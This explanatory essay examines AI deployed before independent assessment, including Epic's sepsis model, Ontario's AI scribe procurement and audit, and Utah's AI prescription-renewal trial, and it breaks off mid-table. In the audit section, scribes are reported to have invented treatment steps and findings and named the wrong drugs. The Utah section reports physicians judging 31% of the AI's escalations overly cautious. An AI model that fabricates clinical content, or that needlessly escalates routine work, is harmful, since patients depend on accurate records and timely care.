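# Trusting AI systems with cybersecurity, medical review and autonomous agent tasks before their safety is independently assessed

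## What independent assessment is, and why AI is used without it

An independent assessment of an AI system is a safety check by people who did not build it, do not sell it and do not gain from its approval, and who have enough access to test its developer's claims. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI gets less such outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. Hospitals, governments and companies use AI anyway, often relying on the developer's claims.

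How often they do so is hard to count because developers publish so little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws on public documents about 30 widely used AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a terminal. Only four had published safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the underlying model. For 135 of the index's 240 safety-related entries, there was no public information. A developer may have run a test without publishing it, but a buyer can't tell. Hospitals do somewhat better with the prediction software in their record systems. In a *Health Affairs* study reported by Healthcare Dive, 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested for bias.

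### The kinds of assessment

People use "tested" and "assessed" for activities that have little in common.

| Kind of check | Who does the checking | What access they have | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | The developer's staff | Everything the developer holds | Faults the staff did not imagine, or have reason to play down |
| Self-attestation | Nobody; the developer signs a statement | None | Anything, since the buyer sees no evidence |
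| Outside tests the developer pays for | A contractor or research group | Whatever the contract grants | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Regulator's review | A government agency | Whatever the law or an agreement obliges the developer to hand over | Products outside the agency's remit, and later changes |
| Academic study after launch | University or hospital researchers | The public product, or the records of places that use it | The product's inner workings, and harm that came before the study |
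| Independent assessment | Outsiders with no stake in approval | Enough to test the claims, including non-public material | Risks outside its scope, and later changes |

The people who know an AI system best work for the company that sells it, while outsiders tend to see only what any customer sees. According to Brundage and colleagues, this was still usual at the end of 2025 for outside evaluators of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). A developer's own tests are therefore useful, and some questions can only be tested by the developer. But a close team may come to share the same blind spots, and the company that sets the pass mark also has an incentive to launch on schedule. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained in a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party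 Evaluations* that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

Self-attestation is a developer's or vendor's own statement that its system meets a requirement, which the buyer or regulator accepts without supporting evidence. It is even weaker than internal testing, which at least leaves results that someone could later ask to see. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a case in which regulators deferred too much to the manufacturer's certification of its own work.

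Outside tests that the developer pays for are the hardest to classify as independent or not. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, presents them as a way to confirm internal findings and add expertise "where appropriate", and in practice the developer usually decides what is appropriate. Developers can also influence the timing and scope of a test and whether anyone else sees the result. A paid test can still be reliable. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to certify their products, and this works because customers avoid products without a trusted mark. The audits of Enron and Wirecard, by contrast, failed under a system in which auditors got most of their revenue from a few large clients. A paid tester's independence therefore depends on whether it could publish a bad result and stay in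 business, and few AI evaluators clearly could. Charitable money pays for some assessments, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes this funding as unpredictable and proposes that developers pay into a common fund instead.

Unlike a contractor or an academic, a regulator can compel disclosure, but only within its remit, which can change. On January 6, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) expect that many generative AI tools that would probably have needed FDA sign-off before can now reach clinics without it. Governments also test some frontier models by agreement with the developers, and testers at the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart have found safety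 problems that developers then fixed before release. Even so, the UK institute's director, Adam Beaumont, has called for "a wide ecosystem of third-party evaluators" beyond government, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*.

Writers use the terms "audit", "assurance" and "third party" differently. An audit is an examination by an outside party of whether a system or organisation meets stated claims or standards. Assurance is the evidence and checking that justify a stated degree of confidence in a claim. Because confidence comes in degrees, Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels. The least clear term is "third party", which *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) applies to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system. Read literally,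 that would include a colleague from another department, who may well benefit if the system is approved.

### What an outside check found: the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. It accounts for about a third of hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use medical record software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score every few minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

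Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model scores a patient who has the condition higher than one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

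In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model, testing it on patients from outside the data Epic had used. The study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, and the model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and raised alerts on 18% of all stays. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight people to find one case.

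Epic's calculations were correct, as Singh said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, but the two sides had measured different things. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model built that way learns to predict sepsis that doctors have already recognised, at about the time they recognise it. An internal test that used the same definition could not have exposed the problem.

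In a later study at the same hospital, researchers used the scores of 77,000 adults to measure how often the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without. It did so 87% of the time over the whole stay, 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). The earlier cutoffs matter because a warning is of little use to a doctor who has already ordered the culture.

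Epic disputed the 2021 findings. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company said the researchers had picked a low threshold suited to a rapid response team, that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that the model would likely have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The last point is fair, and 183 patients is not a small number, although it was only 7% of those with sepsis. The threshold argument is weaker. A different threshold would change the sensitivity and the number of false alarms, but the AUC would stay at 0.63 because it summarises performance across all thresholds.

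Michigan's result was not an outlier. Patel and colleagues pooled three outside studies covering 11 sites and got 0.65, with single sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites a wider range of outside results, from 0.47 to 0.83, so a few hospitals may have got roughly the performance Epic advertised. Outside checks also sometimes confirm the vendor's figures. Epic's separate model for predicting patient deterioration scored 0.79 in the pooled studies, close to Epic's own figure of 0.80. A hospital choosing between the two products in 2019 had no good way to know which product's advertised figures would prove accurate.

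Epic has since replaced the model. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company began work on a new version in February 2021, some months before the Michigan paper appeared, so the paper can't be the only reason for the change. The new version came out in August 2022, when Epic also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. Its first large outside test across several health systems came in February 2026, three and a half years later. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. False alarms remained a burden. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients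 had sepsis.

These studies measured how well the tool predicted, so they don't show that the first version caused deaths. Wong and colleagues leave the effect of either version on deaths to further research. The outside check gave a better estimate of how much the tool helped, about three years after hospitals had begun to rely on it.

### The cost of waiting

Some of the evidence in the Epic case could only have come from use. The researchers in the 2024 study used scores that the model had already produced in routine care. A developer cannot determine in a laboratory how tired nurses respond to the fortieth alert of a shift, or what gets lost when a patient passes from an AI tool to a doctor. Goodman and Morgan, who research clinical safety and worry about the FDA's change of course, still see much to welcome in early medical AI because many Americans struggle to get care at all.

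The best-known attempt to put numbers on delay concerns self-driving cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by the researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In one scenario, cars 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020 and improve with experience until they are about 90% safer. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and the total by 2070 is 580,000. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every one. (Kalra's husband was co-founder of a robotics company, Nuro, at the time; RAND disclosed this and said that it had no influence on the work.)

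The argument is strong, but it depends on already knowing that the cars are 10% safer. Kalra herself said that there was no accepted way to establish this before the cars were in wide use. She also thought that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than a moderate delay would. The case for early use holds when a system is better than what it replaces, which is what an assessment is meant to determine.

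The decision can be put as a comparison. On one side is the benefit people would have gained during the wait: the benefit per month, *b*, times the months the assessment takes, *w*. On the other is the harm the assessment would have prevented: the chance that the system has a serious fault, *p*, times the chance that the assessment finds it, *d*, times the harm the fault does each month, *h*, times the months it would otherwise run before anyone noticed and stopped it, *m*. Going ahead at once is better when

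*b* × *w* > *p* × *d* × *h* × *m*

Suppose a hospital group has a new triage tool that spares 4 patients a month from serious harm (all numbers here are invented). An assessment would take 6 months, so 24 patients would be harmed during the wait whom the tool would have spared. There is a 20% chance that the tool has a serious fault, which would harm 10 patients a month for 12 months, and the assessment would find the fault 75% of the time. The assessment would therefore prevent 0.2 × 0.75 × 10 × 12 = 18 cases of harm on average. This is fewer than 24, so the group should use the tool without waiting for the assessment.

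Changing a single assumption can reverse that answer. If the fault would run for three years before anyone noticed, the 18 becomes 54. If the developer's accuracy figure came from too easy a test and the true benefit is half as large, the 24 falls to 12. An assessment that took only three months would also reverse it. Most of these quantities are unknown at the moment of decision, and the seller of the system is usually best placed to estimate them. The sum also counts all harms equally, regardless of who suffers them or whether they can be undone.

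Instead of launching a model everywhere or waiting, a hospital can run it silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff. This provides evidence at almost no risk to patients, but it has to happen early. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both Epic versions silently side by side but could not, because the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

### Four questions for any deployment

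Understanding a deployment means asking first who decided on it, then what evidence they had, and then who had checked that evidence and whether the checkers stood to gain. Who decided matters because a developer releasing a product, a hospital buying one and an official waiving a rule know different things and answer to different people. Each hospital or health system decided for itself whether to use Epic's sepsis model. The hospitals had Epic's information sheet, with results from three sites. Often nobody outside Epic had checked that evidence, because health systems commonly switch such tools on without validating them locally.

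The last question is what could stop or reverse the deployment, and who would have to act. The time this takes is the *m* in the comparison above, and a published finding may do little to shorten it. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first sepsis model, seven years after it came out and four years after the Michigan study.

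## Ontario's purchase of AI note-taking systems for doctors

Each American hospital or health system made its own decision about Epic's sepsis model, but in Ontario, Canada's most populous province, a government agency did much of the deciding about AI scribes on doctors' behalf. An AI scribe is software that records a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. Ontario's doctors had long asked for help with paperwork, as the broadcaster CHCH reports, and the Ministry of Health started a scribe programme and paid part of its cost. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, then drew up a list of 20 approved vendors in consultation with the ministry and two health bodies, Ontario Health and OntarioMD. According to Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, the arrangement took effect on April 27, 2025 and runs for three years, with an option for a fourth.

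Doctors could buy a scribe from outside the list, or none at all, but Supply Ontario assured clinicians in *Enhancing Patient Care* (2025) that the approved products "meet provincial requirements for clinical functions, data security and privacy". OntarioMD's chief medical officer, Chandi Chandrasena, described the list as "a curated selection built around real-world clinical needs" in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI scribe Vendor of Record (VOR) program created for Ontario doctors* (2025). A family doctor can't realistically test 20 scribes. In a survey mentioned in IAPP's *Ontario's IPC covers potential risks, guardrails as AI meets health care*, about a third of physicians wanted help finding and vetting AI products, which an approved list appears to provide.

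In May 2026 the province's Auditor General, Shelley Spence, published *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, which includes an account of how the 20 vendors got onto the list. Her office reports to the legislature and has no stake in any scribe. It examined the bids, scores and evaluators' comments but did not test the scribes, so the only evidence of their accuracy in this case comes from Supply Ontario's own test.

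### Attestation, then points

Bidders first attested that their scribes met certain requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Evaluators then scored those who attested on 51 requirements, worth up to 530 points in total. A bidder needed 371 points, or 70%, to get onto the list. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario published the maximum score for each criterion and the 20 successful vendors' average.

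| Criterion | Maximum | Average of approved vendors | Average as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 | 86% |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 | 69% |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| System security controls | 63 | 45 | 71% |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Outside auditor's security report | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 | 89% |
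| Clinical format (templates, languages, several speakers) | 47 | 43 | 91% |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Total | 530 | 405 | 76% |

Accuracy was worth 20 points. A vendor could earn 53 by accepting Supply Ontario's contract without changes, and 159 for its local partnerships, experience, ownership, offices and headquarters in the province. No criterion had a minimum score of its own, so a vendor could score zero on one and make up the points on others.

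| Invented bidder | Points lost | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for accuracy, system security controls and bias, full marks otherwise | 20 + 63 + 10 = 93 | 437 | Approved |
| The same, and also zero for the security documents | 93 + 10 + 20 = 123 | 407 | Approved |
| No presence in Ontario, full marks otherwise | 159 | 371 | Approved with nothing to spare |
| No presence in Ontario, one point lost elsewhere | 160 | 370 | Rejected |
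| No presence in Ontario, average marks of the approved vendors otherwise | 261 | 269 | Rejected |

The bidder with 437 points is a hypothetical case that the rules allowed, and the averages suggest that most real vendors scored well above zero on security. The last row shows that the average approved vendor would have missed the pass mark by 102 points without its points for being in Ontario.

A province may have good reasons to prefer local suppliers, since they are easier to sue and the money stays in the local economy. Protecting patients' data is a weaker reason, because vendors already earned points for keeping data in Canada under the privacy criterion. The preference may also have kept a product that doctors liked off the list. Heidi Health, a scribe company that failed to get onto the list, asked doctors in *Dear Canadian clinicians* to lobby Supply Ontario on its behalf. When the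 bidding began, the company was just starting out in Canada and still choosing its first office there. It is unclear whether the 159 points kept it off the list.

Spence recommended giving more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy in future purchases. Supply Ontario refused, replying that the combined weight of its mandatory and technical criteria was appropriate. It has a point about security and privacy, since everything under those two headings, including the documents and the bias controls, adds up to 223 points, or 42% of the total. Its argument is weaker for accuracy, which stays at 20 points however one groups the rows, although the clinical format criterion included some credit for monitoring accuracy over time. Vendors had also met the mandatory criteria by attesting to them. Supply Ontario did agree to set minimum scores in future to ensure "security and privacy controls",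 but its reply does not mention a minimum for accuracy.

### A test with two recordings

To score accuracy, Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The bidders ran them through their scribes on their own premises and sent back the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then compared the notes with what the doctor and patient had said.

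They found mistakes in the notes from all 20 vendors that Supply Ontario went on to approve. Nine scribes made things up. Some added steps to the treatment plan that nobody had mentioned, such as a referral for therapy or a blood test. Others recorded that the doctor had found no masses, or that the patient had anxiety, when neither had come up. Twelve scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen left out key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

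These figures count scribes, so "12 of 20" does not mean that 60% of notes name the wrong drug. Two notes from each product are too few to estimate how often a given scribe makes mistakes. One badly pronounced drug name could have caused the errors in all 12. The evaluation also did not compare the scribes' notes with notes that doctors had typed themselves, which contain errors too.

Two recordings are also too few to show that a product is reliable. A scribe that made a serious mistake in one note out of ten would still get through two recordings without one 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The evaluators would have needed 29 recordings for a 95% chance of catching at least one such mistake.

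Letting vendors work offline made the test even easier. Spence's office pointed out that a vendor could have processed a recording several times, or altered the result, and that a live demonstration would have prevented this. A scribe that makes errors on a particular recording half the time has a 97% chance of producing at least one error-free note in five attempts. There is no evidence that any vendor reran recordings or altered results. But if some did, their products were even worse in ordinary use than in the test, where the results were already poor.

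The months an assessment takes are a reason not to wait for one, but a better test here would have taken little time. The evaluators had already recruited the clinicians and made the recordings. Watching 20 vendors run their software live on a few dozen recordings, instead of two, would probably have taken only weeks in a procurement that lasted many months.

### Security documents that never arrived

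Supply Ontario also asked bidders for evidence that they could protect patients' records. This included a report or certificate from an outside auditor and the bidder's assessments of threats to its system and risks to privacy. A SOC 2 Type 2 report, for example, covers whether a company's security and privacy controls work as intended. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors sent no outside report or certificate, and five sent no threat or privacy assessments. All 20 declared that they kept the necessary documents.

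The bidding rules were partly to blame, since they let vendors give a date for sending the documents instead of the documents themselves. When a vendor did submit a SOC 2 report, the evaluators checked whether it was on time and whether the auditor had noted any exceptions, but not whether it covered risks specific to AI. Supply Ontario accepted, without evidence, vendors' statements that they stored and processed data in Canada. Vendors also described how they guarded against bias, such as a scribe misunderstanding patients with certain accents, but did not have to supply any test results.

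Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff are Ontario family doctors who use scribes and research health technology. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, they argue that the reliance on vendors' unverified statements matters more than the invented blood tests, which made the headlines. They add that the Investigative Journalism Foundation caught one approved vendor using testimonials from doctors who do not exist. They seem right about security, because a doctor who reads the draft note might spot a wrong drug but can't tell from it which country the recording is stored in.

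Supply Ontario has since added a requirement for a yearly SOC 2 report to all its current scribe contracts. For future purchases, it has promised to ask for bias test results and to "consider" live demonstrations. Spence made five recommendations on scribes, but none was for Supply Ontario to retest the accuracy of the 20 products that doctors can already buy.

### The case for the defence

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, gave two answers when the audit came out. One was that the mistakes had happened during testing. "That's not actually in operational use with doctors", he told reporters, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. This is true, but a test is meant to predict what a product will do in use. His answer would be a good one if Supply Ontario had rejected the scribes that failed, or had made the vendors fix the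 faults and then tested again, but the auditors describe no second test.

*Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (105.9 The Region, 2026) reports Crawford's other answer, that medical practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision. This is the more serious defence, because the doctor was in the room, remembers the conversation and knows which drug she prescribed. OntarioMD had also issued guidelines telling doctors to check each note. However, the scribes did not have to include a sign-off step in which the doctor confirms having done so, so nobody can verify that doctors always check. Spence recommended adding such a step, and Supply Ontario agreed to look into whether it is feasible.

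A sign-off would create a record, but a tired doctor can click a button without reading the note. Scribes are meant to reduce the time doctors spend on notes, and careful checking uses up some of the time saved. Omissions, the most common fault in the test, are also harder to catch than a wrong drug name, because nothing in the note shows that, for example, a remark about a patient's low mood is missing. Spence told reporters that she had warned her doctor, who was using a scribe, about the shortcomings of such tools (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026).

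Two further points count in the programme's favour. First, the audit identifies no patient harmed by an approved scribe's mistake. After a year of use, that is some evidence of safety, but such harm is hard to notice. A false entry usually does its damage later, when another clinician relies on it, and by then few people would think to blame the software. Second, the testing took place in 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since, so the same vendors' scribes would very likely make fewer mistakes today. But if the products have changed that much, Supply Ontario's evaluators have not examined the versions now in use, and doctors can learn little about those versions from the scores.

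Supply Ontario invited further vendors to apply in January 2026, four months before the audit appeared (Supply Ontario, 2026). A national programme also draws on the Ontario list and aims to give up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a funded scribe licence for a year. In August 2026 a working group at the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, discussed that programme and judged the inaccuracies "a manageable risk provided procurement discipline and human review are in place". Spence's office had found gaps in both procurement discipline and human review.

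### Whether England checks more

Spence cited England as a better example. In April 2025 NHS England, which leads the country's health service, told hospitals and clinicians to use only scribes that, in the auditors' words, "have been assessed for safety and compliance". The assessment was registration as a Class I medical device with the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

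The English requirement was much closer to Ontario's attestation stage than to an independent assessment. Class I is the lowest of the UK's risk classes, and manufacturers of low-risk devices declare their own compliance with the rules, as MHRA's *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025) explains. Outside organisations, known as approved bodies, examine only medium-risk and high-risk devices. The regulator can ask for more technical documents when a manufacturer registers, but registration "does not represent any form of accreditation, certification, approval or endorsement", according to MHRA's *Register medical devices to place on the market*. MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* lists TORTUS, a well-known British scribe, as "self-declared" Class I.

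The NHS itself seems to have confused registration with accreditation. An official notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, required scribe suppliers to hold "class 1 Medical Device Accreditation", although the regulator says explicitly that registering is not accreditation. Many vendors either had not registered or did not advertise it. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a review from November 2025, covers 118 scribes on the UK market, only nine of which explicitly claimed Class I status.

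England also has a list of suppliers, called the Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* states that staff carry out only "preliminary completion checks" on what suppliers send in, and that NHS England does not endorse any of the suppliers. According to the registry's page, the local NHS organisation is responsible for all assurance and decisions. English hospitals can learn from these documents that nobody has checked the products for them, whereas Ontario's doctors had been told that someone had.

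Eleven weeks after the audit, the rule that Spence had praised stopped applying. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on July 29, states that a scribe is not a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review. Nor is software that drafts letters or suggests billing-style clinical codes from words spoken in the consultation. A scribe becomes a device when its manufacturer intends it to help with diagnosis or treatment, for instance by proposing diagnoses or ordering tests. If doctors are meant to rely on its output for a diagnosis, it can fall into Class IIa, and the manufacturer then needs a certificate from an outside body.

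Whether a scribe is a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer claims in its instructions and advertising. In the guidance's example, two scribes work identically, but only one is a medical device, because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". Unintended outputs alone do not change a product's status, although the regulator expects manufacturers to design against them. A scribe built to suggest blood tests is therefore a medical device, while one that invents a blood test by mistake, as some did in Ontario, may not be. Classifying products by their purpose makes sense, but an invented test is more worrying for a patient than a suggested one.

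In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians argues that summarising is never neutral, because the software selects what is important enough to include. The College also expects more of the blame for mistakes to fall on individual clinicians and hospitals. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, critics complain that the policy relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026) reports that England's health safety investigator has since opened an inquiry into the technology.

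England still asks for more than Ontario did in some respects, whatever a scribe's legal status. Suppliers must meet a clinical safety standard and show evidence of benefit in the NHS. Each organisation that adopts a scribe should appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and collect its own data on errors, separately from the manufacturer's. NHS England and the regulator also tell hospital boards, in the joint letter *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), to secure contractual rights to audit performance, including when the supplier updates the AI model. A hospital's own staff do most of this work, and they have reasons to want the purchase to succeed. But someone at the hospital is responsible for looking for mistakes after the scribe goes into use, whereas Ontario's evaluators had finished by that point.

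### Tools that nobody approved

An approved list protects only the people who use the tools on it. On September 23, 2024, seven months before Ontario's list took effect, doctors at an Ontario hospital met by video to discuss patients with liver disease. An AI note-taker called Otter.ai joined the call, recorded it and emailed a summary and a link to the transcript to the people invited. Nobody at the hospital had approved the tool, and the doctors learned from the email that it had been on the call.

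The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) explains how this happened. The Otter account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. He had used his personal email address for the meeting group, against hospital policy, and the organiser had never removed him from the recurring invitation. When he installed Otter on his own device in September 2024, the software found the meeting in his calendar and followed the link.

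The transcript covered seven patients, with their names, diagnoses and treatment. The hospital asked the 65 people on the mailing list to delete the email. Of these, 53 replied that they had done so or had never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital also told its former physician to ask Otter to delete the recording. He did not respond, and the commissioner's office later criticised the hospital for not asking Otter directly. The hospital reported the breach in December, almost three months after the meeting. It has since blocked such tools on its network and rewritten its training, which had not mentioned AI when the physician took it.

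No assessment of Otter's accuracy or security would have prevented this. The software worked as designed, and the failure came from an old calendar invitation and a meeting without a waiting room. The commissioner's office recommended that hosts admit each participant by hand. The case also partly supports Ontario's decision to release a list quickly. Doctors were already bringing in their own AI tools, and a doctor with an approved scribe has less reason to install an unapproved one. Anyone planning a slow, thorough assessment has to consider what people will use in the meantime.

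It is harder to say how common unapproved tools are, because the companies that measure the problem tend to sell products to address it. The most widely reported figure comes from Imprivata, which sells software for controlling who can log in to hospital systems. In a survey it commissioned of 250 US health care leaders responsible for security or AI strategy, 72% said that their organisations deploy AI tools or agents without formal IT approval. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) calls this a "stunning stat". *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) restores the qualifier "at least occasionally", which makes the figure less striking, because a hospital where one department had skipped approval once would count towards the 72%. Brinsa also notes that Imprivata's report gives no response rate, does not explain how it recruited respondents and ends with a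 product pitch.

A survey by Wolters Kluwer (2026), another company that sells software to hospitals, found that 40% of the health care workers and administrators who answered had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work, and nearly 20% had used one. Neither survey can show what share of tools go unapproved or whether patients were harmed, but both make it unlikely that the use of unapproved tools is rare.

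The tools can also increasingly do more than listen. In Imprivata's survey, 28% of organisations already had AI agents in routine use and 44% were testing them. At 35% of organisations, agents in clinical work ran under a clinician's delegated identity, which can give the software the same access to records as that clinician. Even so, 86% of the leaders were fairly confident that they could fully control their agents. Reports of unapproved tools were most common where a chief AI officer ran AI strategy (73%, compared with 44% where the head of information security did). Imprivata suggests that AI officers are better at finding such tools, but they may also be more willing to allow them, and the survey data can't separate the two explanations.

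## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In Utah, a company called Doctronic is testing software that decides whether patients should keep taking their medicines. The software is eventually meant to send renewals to pharmacies without waiting for a doctor. Utah's licensing rules reserve that decision for licensed professionals, so in October 2025 state officials agreed not to enforce some of those rules against Doctronic for 12 months. This arrangement is called a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator relaxes a rule for one product for a limited time, under agreed conditions and monitoring.

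Utah's legislature set up the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024, and the office runs the sandbox. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can waive a rule only if the head of the agency that regulates the field also signs. For medicine, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. The office runs these pilots mainly to gather evidence on whether a rule should change. It can end a pilot at any time and for any reason, and it stresses that taking part is not a state endorsement.

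### What the agreement allows

The office published the contract as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), although both state directors and Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, had signed it by October 24, 2025. The service went live in December (Deseret News, 2026), and the state announced it on January 6.

A patient opens an account, proves who she is and uploads a photo of her pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the photo with prescription records in the Surescripts network. A chatbot then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose, and after a limited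 number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician.

The agreement covers about 190 drugs. Most are common treatments for long-term conditions, such as statins, blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and contraceptives. It excludes controlled substances and injectables, but it includes blood thinners such as apixaban, and at first it also included flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

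The software must hand a case to a licensed physician if the request falls outside the guidelines, the information conflicts, the patient may be having complications from the drug, or Surescripts lists a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complex cases but doesn't specify them.

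Doctors' checks become lighter over three phases:

| Phase in the signed agreement | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review |

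Published accounts of these phases conflict. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but the signed agreement counted the first 250 patients, regardless of medication. The state later changed the rule to one closer to the January report. Each group of medicines now moves to phase two separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample, but under the agreement physicians review every decision in phase two and sampling begins only in phase three.

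The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no passing scores. The office must therefore judge whether the results are good enough, although it says in its FAQ that a tool "ordinarily" has to reach a numeric agreement rate before it advances.

### The evidence before launch

Doctronic's application relied on a study of its own software. Pavelle and his co-founder, the physician Adam Oskowitz, were among its authors. The study compared the AI with board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Experts reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed and judged the AI's performance better in 36.1% of them.

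The second figure was the most widely reported. A spokeswoman for the state's commerce department told Axios that the AI's prescription recommendations had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the data impressed the department.

But the study covered urgent-care patients, who arrive with a new complaint that the clinician has to diagnose and decide how to treat, rather than patients seeking renewals. A patient renewing a blood pressure tablet usually has no complaint. The risk is that something has changed without her noticing, such as her kidney function, and the study did not test whether the AI would find that out.

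Several outside doctors and pharmacists licensed in Utah, whom the state has not named, reviewed the plan's list of drugs and recommended removing some. The state reports that it adopted many of their other suggestions. In its accounts, the state describes no outside test of the software itself before launch.

This evidence was thin, but a sandbox is meant to produce evidence, and phase one protects patients in the meantime because a doctor approves each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. Hospitals can take a similar precaution by running a prediction model silently before anyone acts on its scores. The bigger decision is whether to let the software act before a doctor does in phase two, and that depends on what can be learned from phase one.

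### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the trial's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9%, according to TechTarget, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. Physicians called 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

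Converted to 100 typical requests, the results look like this:

| What happened | Requests out of 100 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal; first physician agreed | 66 |
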